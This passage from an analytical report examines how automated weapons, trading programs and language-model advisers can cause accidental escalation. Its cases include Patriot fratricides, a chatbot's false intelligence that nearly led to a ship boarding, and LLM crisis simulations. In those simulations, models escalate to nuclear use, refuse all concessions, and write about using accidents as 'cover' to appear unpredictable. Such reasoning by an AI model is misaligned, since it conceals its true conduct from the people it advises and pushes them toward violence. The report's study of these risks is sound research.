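The batteries also shared a mistaken planning assumption that missile attacks would be heavy, which would call for fast, largely automatic defence. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, against 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. As an illustration, if a Patriot recognised every real missile but also mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. With 900 real missiles and the same error rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. A crew trained to expect 900 missiles would trust the computer far too much when only nine came, and so would every other crew with the same training.

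Many batteries shared these weaknesses but they shot down only two aircraft, possibly because a person at each battery decided whether to fire, so a false track at one did not commit the others. This fits Scharre's view that people keep a machine's error from multiplying. However, the triggers were also local, since a ghost track needs radars close together and the Tornado's battery was short of equipment that others presumably had. A count of the false tracks that crews rejected would be the best evidence that they prevented other mistaken shots, but neither Ding nor Brookings gives one. In the F/A-18's case, the operator added little protection because he approved the recommendation "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had, according to a Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes. Human approval also did not prevent the second mistaken shot from the Gettysburg.

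The F-16 incident came closest to an exchange of fire. Patriot radars had locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared them, and this pilot treated the lock as a threat and attacked. One faulty machine was enough to cause this because the pilot reacted to what it did. The pilot and the Patriot crew were on the same side and could establish the facts afterwards, which rivals would find much harder.

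As a remedy, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over each engagement. Ding doubts that this would have helped much in 2003, because even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer.

The Army's later rules let crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose automatic mode and usually do. The computers had wrongly assigned the F/A-18 and the Tornado to those two classes, so the manual rule would protect neither jet if a computer made the same errors today. Because the rule depends on the computer's classification, an assessor should ask which category a misidentified aircraft would fall into. The Army also upgraded the software after 2003, which may have made these errors rarer.

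Ding puts most of the blame on how the Army bought the system. The manufacturer, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers set the requirements, then design, build and test the product. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel and issued it anyway.

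An earlier Patriot failure shows how the way operators use a system can trigger a shared flaw. In the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error made the Patriot less precise the longer it ran without a restart. A battery that had run for too long failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer running for so long. Any battery with the same software would have developed the same error after running that long without a restart.

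Ding acknowledges that the ghost tracks were hard to foresee, so a better process would not have caught everything. But testers had recorded the flaw behind the Tornado's loss before the war. An assessor can ask the maker for a list of faults that testers have reported but engineers have not fixed, which costs far less than a new trial.

### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, but the missile carried no warhead. According to The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’*, it took off from an air force base near Sirsa in northern India, flew for about seven minutes and hit the boundary wall of a small house at Mian Channu in Pakistan's Punjab province.

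Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March. India's defence ministry first publicly acknowledged the launch the next day, expressing regret and blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Kadidal (2022), writing for Janes, quotes an air force notice of 23 August that instead blamed three officers for deviating from standard procedures. The government dismissed all three.

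The air force gave more detail to the Delhi High Court in March 2024. A road convoy carrying the missiles was about to move as part of an inspection. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reports that the missile's "combat connectors", presumably the cables used to prepare and fire it, had stayed attached to a junction box. The air force said the convoy commander should have made sure the crew disconnected every missile on the launcher. Its inquiry had heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*.

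One of the dismissed officers, Abhinav Sharma, disputes this. NDTV reported that Sharma, who was the engineering officer at the time, contends that he acted in "complete obedience" of the procedures. In *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2023), the Delhi High Court gave the government six weeks to reply and declined to suspend his dismissal while the case went on, but it did not decide who was right.

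The dispute matters for judging whether the cause was shared. If the officers broke a sound rule, the fault lay mainly with one crew on one day. If they followed the rule and the missile still launched, the rule or the launcher was defective, and every unit with the same rule and launcher faced the same risk. Even on the air force's account, one person's omission could have left several missiles connected at once, though only one launched.

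Inquiries into military accidents tend to blame the people at the scene. Ding notes that serving officers usually run them and may be reluctant to implicate the officials who bought the equipment. The 153-page American report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which built the Aegis system. Ding also describes a possible machine cause that the crew could not easily have noticed. The ships' computers may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received the height of an aircraft that really was descending. This is one of several explanations, but when an official finding cites "human error", an assessor should still investigate what the equipment allowed or encouraged people to do.

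A lawyer for the Indian government told the court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissals, so he had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was. Pakistan did not fire back, and the lawyer said it had taken the matter to the United Nations.

Pakistan's restraint is easier to understand because a single missile is an unlikely way to start a war, this one did little damage, and the two countries were not in a military crisis. These circumstances all favoured an innocent explanation, but Pakistan's officers could not have relied on all of them during the flight, because a missile without a warhead looks much like an armed one on radar. Seven minutes would also have left little time for a hotline call. India's two-day public silence did less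 harm than it might have during a crisis, when Pakistan would have had to decide how to interpret the missile without waiting for an explanation.

The launch is a useful comparison because no AI appears in any of the Indian accounts. It shows that a rival can tolerate one mistaken missile in a calm period. It gives much less reason to expect the same tolerance for ten missiles in one evening, which a faulty program might launch but a crew could hardly launch through one omission. India had full access to its own launcher, crew and records, yet it first blamed a malfunction and five months later blamed its officers. After a machine error that nobody can reproduce, a government might have no reliable explanation to offer its rival for weeks.

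### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published the story for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the steps that CNN described:

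1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other transmissions. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
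4. Commanders began to prepare an interception. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the operation ended before anyone acted at sea and that the ship continued its voyage.

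CNN cited four unnamed people, two of whom described the boarding preparations. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The many other outlets that carried the story were repeating CNN's account, and it is unknown whether the four sources were independent of one another. The story is plausible and specific, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the Patriot incidents, which official inquiries examined.

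The public accounts also leave out important details. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not specify where it was bound. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of system would affect how many other analysts, American or foreign, might have received the same wrong answer. The accounts also don't explain why officials took a second look. The same safeguard should work next time if the rules require a second look before every boarding, but it may not if one person happened to be suspicious.

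The AI merged the secret and public information into a single conclusion. A reader might have mistaken this for agreement between two kinds of source, although a single program had combined them. Officials caught the error by checking the original intelligence, much as officers in 1979 had checked the sensor data.

Second, AI put the finding into the usual format, which Schuler suggests made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Clumsy wording or a missing source can alert an experienced reader to weak work, and a program that writes fluently removes such clues without improving the work. An armed force could measure this effect by giving one group of reviewers a false finding as rough notes and another group the same finding as a finished report, then counting how many in each group ask to see the manifest.

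Some people think AI is getting too much of the blame. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (环球时报, the Chinese newspaper Global Times, 2026) reports that many social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for existing weaknesses in its intelligence work. They pointed out that American intelligence had been badly wrong before, about Iraq's weapons and about a medicine factory that the United States bombed in Sudan. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot's error happened under direct human supervision.

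This objection is largely right about responsibility. An analyst chose to trust the chatbot, and commanders acted on a report whose evidence they had apparently not seen. The history also shows that removing the chatbot would not remove false intelligence. But AI may still have made a difference. The error about Iraq took years and involved many analysts, whereas here, by CNN's account, one analyst could turn a cargo list into a finished report without a colleague having to read the evidence. Measuring how much the chatbot added would require one group of analysts to judge manifests with it, another to judge the same manifests without it, and reviewers to count each group's false findings.

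According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no joint guidelines for catching them. Different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures. This variety might make simultaneous errors less likely, though the studies of language models give reason for caution. Without a common checking procedure, an error from one organisation may reach another that cannot tell how carefully it was checked. A review may also come too late or miss the problem. In another case, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that one target was a school.

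One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the Chinese ship by force would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but a war would have needed further decisions in both Washington and Beijing. The boarding party would have found no nuclear components, which might have led the Americans to withdraw and apologise. But an armed struggle on deck could have killed people before anyone searched the hold and discovered the mistake.

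The operation's slow pace helped, because a ship takes hours or days to cross a sea and a boarding party needs time to reach it. If commanders had responded to the same report with a missile strike, officials might have had far less time to find the mistake and no way to undo the attack. When an assessor considers where a command may use AI-written intelligence, the speed and reversibility of the actions that depend on it matter as much as the chatbot's error rate.

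### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could other units make the same error? | Time to react | Between states? | Who stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, because of a known flaw in how the Patriot classified targets | About a minute | Yes, but allies | Nobody |
| F-16, 2003 | Probably, since Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft | Not stated, presumably very short | No | The pilot, by destroying the battery |
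| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, where Patriot radars stood close together | Very short | No | Nobody |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Only if the procedure or the launcher was at fault | About seven minutes of flight | Yes, rivals | Nobody stopped the missile; Pakistan did not retaliate |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown | Long enough for a review | Yes, rivals | Officials who checked the original intelligence |

No public case yet shows identical machine errors on both sides driving an exchange of fire, and none of these cases involved many copies of one program attacking the same false target together. A flash war would require shared flaws, speed and rivalry at once. The Patriots had shared flaws and very little time, but the aircraft they hit belonged to their own side. The BrahMos launch and the planned boarding involved rivals, but the launch appears to have been a human mistake, and the boarding plan moved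 slowly enough for people to catch it.

It is little reassurance that this has not happened, because armed forces have only recently begun to use language models widely. If, for illustration, the relevant period is three years and each year carries the same independent chance of a case, the absence of any case rules out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above 63%. Very few people would put the danger nearly that high, but, as with the nuclear alarms, the count alone is not enough to establish that they are right.

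The public record is also selective. The Patriot incidents killed allied and American aircrew and led to official inquiries, while the planned boarding became public only about half a year later, through anonymous sources. Errors that are caught early may never become known outside the command where they happened. Ding studied only American cases, partly because he could interview the people involved and use the archives, and few other armed forces publish as much. Journalists and investigators also pay most attention to alarming errors. The number of known cases therefore gives little idea of how common such errors are, and could make them seem either rarer or more common than they are.

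Even if rival machines made the same error during a battle, outsiders might struggle to recognise it. Investigators would need the inputs and decisions that both sides' systems recorded, with timestamps accurate enough to put the events in order. Neither government would have much reason to give those records to the other, and each might prefer to say its rival had fired first.

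## Tracing how one side's error draws a response from the other

Pakistan did not fire back in 2022 when India launched a missile into its territory by mistake, so the incident did not escalate. For an error to widen a conflict, the rival has to see something, misread it and respond, and the first state then has to respond in turn. An assessor can examine each step separately and ask what would stop the chain there.

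### From the error to the second response

Suppose, purely for illustration, that states A and B both patrol a disputed strait and that A uses armed drones.

1. A's drones mistake a flare from one of B's fishing boats for a missile launch. A different kind of sensor could expose the mistake, as could a person who wonders why a fishing boat would fire a missile.
2. The drones attack the boats. B could not see the mistake, but it can see the attack. The chain would stop here if the drones had to wait for approval, or carried no weapons.
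3. B's commanders decide what the attack means. A single shot in calm times, like India's missile, would suggest an accident, and a prompt admission by A would help.
4. B responds. It might demand an explanation, which gives both sides time, or it might strike the drones' base.
5. A decides what B's strike means. If A has not yet discovered its own error, it knows of no reason for the strike. Checking the drones' recordings before doing anything else could stop the chain.
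6. A strikes back. Both sides have now lost people, so discovering the flare may no longer end the fighting.

Assessors can easily overlook step 5. Johnson warns that when a threatened state responds aggressively, the state that provoked it may mistake the response for unprovoked hostility. A shared error makes this mistake more likely. If A's other systems have the same flaw, they will confirm that the boat launched a missile, and A will believe that B fired first.

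Johnson also suggests that AI could lead a state to misjudge how far its rival thinks the conflict has gone. In the example, A thinks it has fired once in self-defence, while B thinks A has started a war. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, argues that military AI's effect on escalation will depend heavily on what states believe it can do. If A has boasted that its drones never make mistakes, B has less reason to think the shot was an error.

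An assessor could estimate the probability of each link and multiply the estimates. Suppose that in calm times an error leads to a visible attack 50% of the time, the rival thinks the attack is deliberate 20% of the time, and each of the two violent responses follows 50% of the time. Then 2.5% of errors lead to the whole chain. If a crisis raises all four probabilities to 80%, that share rises to 41%.

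Averaging each link's probability over calm and crisis before multiplying would understate this danger. If one error in ten happens during a crisis, the true probability of the whole chain is about 6.3%, but multiplying the four averages gives 3.9%. The links tend to fail together, as the machines do, so an assessor should calculate the chain separately for a crisis.

### Why simultaneous failures look like an attack

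Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a commander loses contact with three coastal radars at once. Beforehand, the chance that an attack was under way was 1 in 1,000. An attack would silence all three radars half the time. Without an attack, each radar is out of action 1% of the time.

If the commander assumes that the radars fail independently, the chance that all three are out of action without an attack is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that an attack is under way is then:

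(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.000001) = 99.8%

Now suppose that a tenth of the failures are shared (a beta factor of 0.1). All three radars then fail together about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times as often as before. The same formula now gives a 33% probability of an attack, down from near certainty, even though the commander has seen exactly the same thing in both cases.

| Share of failures that are shared | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 1,000 beforehand | Chance of attack if it was 1 in 100 beforehand |
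|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% |

The last column could represent a crisis, when an attack is more likely even before any radar goes silent. The same failure is then much more alarming, even to a commander who fully accounts for shared faults. A fourth silent radar of the same type would barely change the 33%, because whatever disabled the first three would probably disable the fourth.

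Suppose state B sees ten of state A's drones fire at once. To judge whether A ordered the attack or the drones had a common fault, B would need to know how much software the drones share, which A probably keeps secret. A could tell B that a common fault was to blame, but a state that had attacked on purpose might say the same.

### When each response is slightly larger than the last

Suppose two automated forces take turns, with one move every two seconds, and each move uses 1.1 times as much force as the one before. After 100 seconds, or 50 further moves, the force used per move has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If each move instead uses 0.9 times as much force as the one before, the force used per move falls to about half a per cent of its starting level over the same period, and the total never exceeds ten times the force of the first move.

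The two sides need not respond in the same proportion. If A responds with 1.2 times the force B just used, and B responds with 0.8 times the force A used, each round multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the exchange dies away. If B instead responds with 0.9 times the force A used, each round multiplies the force by 1.08, and the exchange grows. One side can therefore sometimes end an exchange by responding with less force than the other used, even if the other always responds with more.

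The interval between moves determines whether anyone can step in. With a ratio of 1.1 and a move every two seconds, the force grows about fourfold if an officer takes 30 seconds to halt the exchange, and about 300-fold if the officer takes two minutes. With one move a day, the force would take 50 days to grow 117-fold, and governments could meet many times before then.

An assessor can estimate one side's ratio by feeding its systems simulated attacks of different sizes and measuring the responses. The rival's ratio is harder to estimate. Either ratio might also change during a fight, for instance if a system fires everything it has once its losses pass some limit.

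### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report on the events, written by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The quoted account concerns the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares.

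1. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number that had changed hands in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast but hold few contracts for long. Trading volume rose, and the selling program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the report's warning that high volume does not always mean there are enough willing buyers.
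3. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of orders to buy remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds.
4. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling program kept running until 2:51, so the recovery began before it had finished.
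5. Some individual shares went on falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, a few of them at a penny or at $100,000. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Step 2 is a feedback loop like the one in the drone example. Suppose, as a simplification, that each contract the program sold led to the same number of trades in the next minute, as fast traders passed it among themselves. For each contract it had sold, the program would then sell 9% of that number. The loop would grow if each contract led to more than 11 trades and die away if it led to fewer.

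Researchers still dispute parts of this account. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. According to the later, published version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, other researchers found that about half of the fund's orders were of that kind. Both versions of the study find that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell, or did not cause the crash, but the earlier one adds that they made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders.

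A London trader, Navinder Sarao, was also trading that day. To push prices down, he used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that these made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the E-mini's books, and that he admitted contributing to the imbalance. He cancelled them at 2:40, about five minutes before the pause. Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash, which fairly summarizes the evidence.

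The CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. It had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend such pauses, and the price did begin to recover when trading resumed.

The selling program followed its users' instructions, and the other programs were not copies of it. The crash therefore shows that different programs can drive one another to a result that none of their owners wanted. An assessor who finds that two rivals' systems share no software has ruled out a disaster caused by identical machines making the same mistake, but not one caused by this kind of interaction.

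### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a single faulty server cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had bought or sold the full amount. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was filled. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

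When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth turned on Power Peg and kept sending orders. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the server.

Staff could have caught the fault before trading began, because an internal system sent them 97 emails naming Power Peg from about 8 a.m., but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, they saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced that limit. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the trading system, so technicians looked for the cause while it kept trading.

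One attempted repair made the losses worse. The technicians removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, presumably because it was the most recent change. This left all eight with the old code, so Power Peg began to run on the other seven too. A decision made under pressure had turned a local fault into a shared one. A military crew that responds to a failure by returning every unit to an earlier software version could spread a fault in the same way.

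The Knight case is strong evidence that a machine can do great harm before people understand what is wrong, but it is weaker evidence for a chain reaction between rivals, because most of the damage the SEC describes fell on Knight itself. Knight's trades did affect the wider market, moving prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks where they made up over half of the trading.

### Where the comparison with war fails

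Knight's server could send orders for as long as it stayed connected, whereas weapons run out. In the feedback example, if the first move were a single missile, the two sides would have to fire nearly 1,300 missiles in 100 seconds for the exchange to grow 117-fold. Two patrols with 20 missiles each would run out after about half a minute. Those missiles might still sink several ships, but the automated exchange would then end unless other forces joined in.

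Weapons also take time to travel. The Indian missile flew for about seven minutes, whereas a trade takes a tiny fraction of a second. Flight time doesn't guarantee a pause, because a system could respond to a launch before the missile arrived. But a two-second cycle is plausible only for forces very close together, or for cyberattacks and jamming, which take effect almost at once.

Political decisions can also limit escalation. A trading program is built to trade and can place its next order without anyone's permission. States usually fight for some further purpose, so their leaders can accept a loss if a wider war would not serve it. This makes it hard for a brief exchange between machines to become a long war without human consent, although leaders who believe a false report may well give that consent.

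War is more dangerous than a market for at least two reasons. When prices fall far enough, buyers see bargains and return, which helps to stop the fall, whereas losses in battle can create pressure for revenge. Deaths in an exchange of fire are also permanent, while most share prices recovered within the hour.

### The RAND war game

War games include the political decisions, because people play the governments. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a war game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies all had many autonomous weapons. An article by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) describes the moves.

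The American side began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect. The United States and Japan then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On its AI's advice, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.

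China then used submarines and drones to try to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

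RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the moves it describes show misunderstanding more clearly than speed. The one-ship blockade, which was not a malfunction, confused the Americans because they could not work out what the AI was trying to achieve. China may also have thought it safe to attack uncrewed vehicles, and this helped lead to the sinking of a crewed submarine. Humans decided to sink it, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the first deaths.

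RAND's researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hesitate and nobody dies when a drone is lost. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, but that left China to choose when to escalate. A government that appears to be losing may therefore find the safer arrangement hard to keep.

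The game gives an assessor possible misunderstandings to look for, but one game cannot show how often any of this would happen. Different players might have ignored the lost aircraft, and the players' ideas about future AI shaped how the systems behaved. Experiments with language models as players can repeat a scenario many times, though they have their own weaknesses.

### Could machines fight a flash war?

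Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons will make crises less stable. They quote a Cold War definition under which a weapon is destabilising if it gives a state reason to attack quickly, before it has had time to collect reliable information. In their view, competition drives states to automate because a force that waits for human approval will lose to a faster one. They cite Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would give machines lethal authority only for tasks that require faster reactions than humans have, but that it might have to reconsider if a rival went further.

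Fast weapons are even more dangerous in large groups. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues convincingly that nobody could test in advance how two rival swarms would react to each other. A state can test its swarm only against its own guess at the enemy's software, because the enemy will not share the real software. Trading firms face a similar difficulty, although they can watch how rival programs behave in the market every day.

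A flash war might also be hard to stop. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans write of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. It warns that such speed could complicate both managing escalation and ending a war. A government that orders a ceasefire must reach all its machines, and the rival may think the order was a trick until the last one stops.

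Sceptics can reply that these predictions concern forces that barely existed when they were made. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) argues that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate. For a flash war to occur, both sides would have to let machines use force without approval, each round would have to be larger than the last, and the exchange would have to do serious harm before people stopped it or the ammunition ran out. This could happen between two swarms at close range, but it is much harder to see how it could happen between two countries' missile forces without human decisions along the way.

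Some argue that machines could make escalation less likely. Altmann and Sauer report the argument that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can delay returning fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. The Forge, an Australian military website, describes the related view that autonomous weapons do not escalate conflicts because they keep soldiers out of danger. Machines can also reduce misreading. If a program on the Vincennes had compared the aircraft's recorded altitude with the crew's reports, it might have given the captain a reason to wait.

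The RAND game gives this reply mixed support. China did not respond to the automated missile defences, and the allies did not use lethal force until they had lost an uncrewed ship and several uncrewed aircraft. But the absence of crews may have tempted China to attack in the first place. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals states send each other, especially signals that a state wants to de-escalate, and better measurements of an aircraft's height would not help with that.

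A commander's settings also affect whether a machine gives people time to decide. A drone can hold fire while someone checks the facts, but a commander who expects an attack may fear losing the whole swarm to the first salvo and set the drones to fire without waiting. Players in the RAND game changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. If real commanders do the same, they will reduce human control just when the rival is most likely to misread an error. An assessor should therefore find out which settings a force would use in a crisis, and measure its response ratio and reaction time with those settings instead of its cautious peacetime ones.

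## Testing language models as advisers in a crisis

An assessor can read a drone's crisis settings in its software, but a language model that advises military staff has no setting for how forceful its advice will be. The assessor therefore has to test it in invented crises and record what it recommends. A model's advice can be dangerous even if the model controls no weapon, as when commanders prepared to board the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

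### How a simulated crisis works

A researcher writes a crisis scenario and gives the model a role in it, such as security adviser to one of the governments. The model usually chooses from a list of moves, which might range from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike, and the researcher rates each move on a scale of escalation. In some tests, the model makes only one choice. In longer games, the model's instructions for each turn include the results of the previous one, and other models or people play the rival states.

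A model may respond differently each time, so the researcher runs each simulated crisis more than once. Human experts should play the same crises, because a model that threatens force in half of them is more aggressive than people only if people do so less often.

Running the same crisis scenario repeatedly separates a model's tendency to escalate from random variation in its answers. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each recommend a nuclear threat 20% of the time. The steady model always recommends it in the same fifth of crises and never in the others, while the erratic model has a 20% chance of recommending it in any crisis. If five headquarters each consult their own copy of the steady model, all five copies recommend the threat in 20% of crises. With the erratic model, all five recommend it in only 0.03% of crises, though at least one does in 67%. A leader who followed the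 majority would make the threat in 20% of crises with the steady model and about 6% with the erratic one.

### Early studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each country chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiating trade agreements to launching a nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, others with no conflict. The researchers tested five models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow human preferences.

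All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. Countries tended to build up their arms against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

In each game, copies of a single model ran all eight countries, with no human players. The study therefore shows what can happen when rivals rely on the same model, but it can't show whether sharing a model made escalation worse, because no game mixed different models.

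For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan a response to China's reaction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, simulated teams facing the same choices.

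Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to people. Among teams that had begun with de-escalatory moves, 65% of the human teams acted aggressively after the misfire, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure could plausibly be between 50% and 78%, so the difference from GPT-4 may be due to chance, but the differences from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are more convincing.

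The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another. Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, but neither description significantly changed the models' choices. A commander who asked one of these models to play several advisers with different outlooks might therefore have received much the same advice from each.

### Payne's nuclear crises

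Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each also announced an intention, which it was free to ignore.

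At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each step or went further. Each model has a total of 14 because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike | Threat to destroy cities | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
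| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through a rule that simulated accidents |

With so few games, most of these differences could be chance. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is less likely to be, since it used tactical weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, and the instructions for one included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

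All three models avoided concessions. Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

The game also simulated accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with a more severe one, and only that model would know this was an accident. Worryingly, each of the three models wrote at least once about turning its own accident to advantage. Claude reasoned that an accident could "provide cover" for deliberate escalation, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini wrote that theirs made them look like unpredictable madmen. Payne quotes examples but does not count them. Still, promptly admitting a mistake is one of the best ways to stop a rival from retaliating, and an adviser that reasons this way may discourage a government from doing so.

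The accident rule distorted the results too. A critique on the discussion site LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only make a move more severe and that they happened 46 times. They caused two of the three full nuclear wars, and both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, although Payne writes in some of his paper's notes that it chose all-out war. The totals for tactical strikes may also include accidents.

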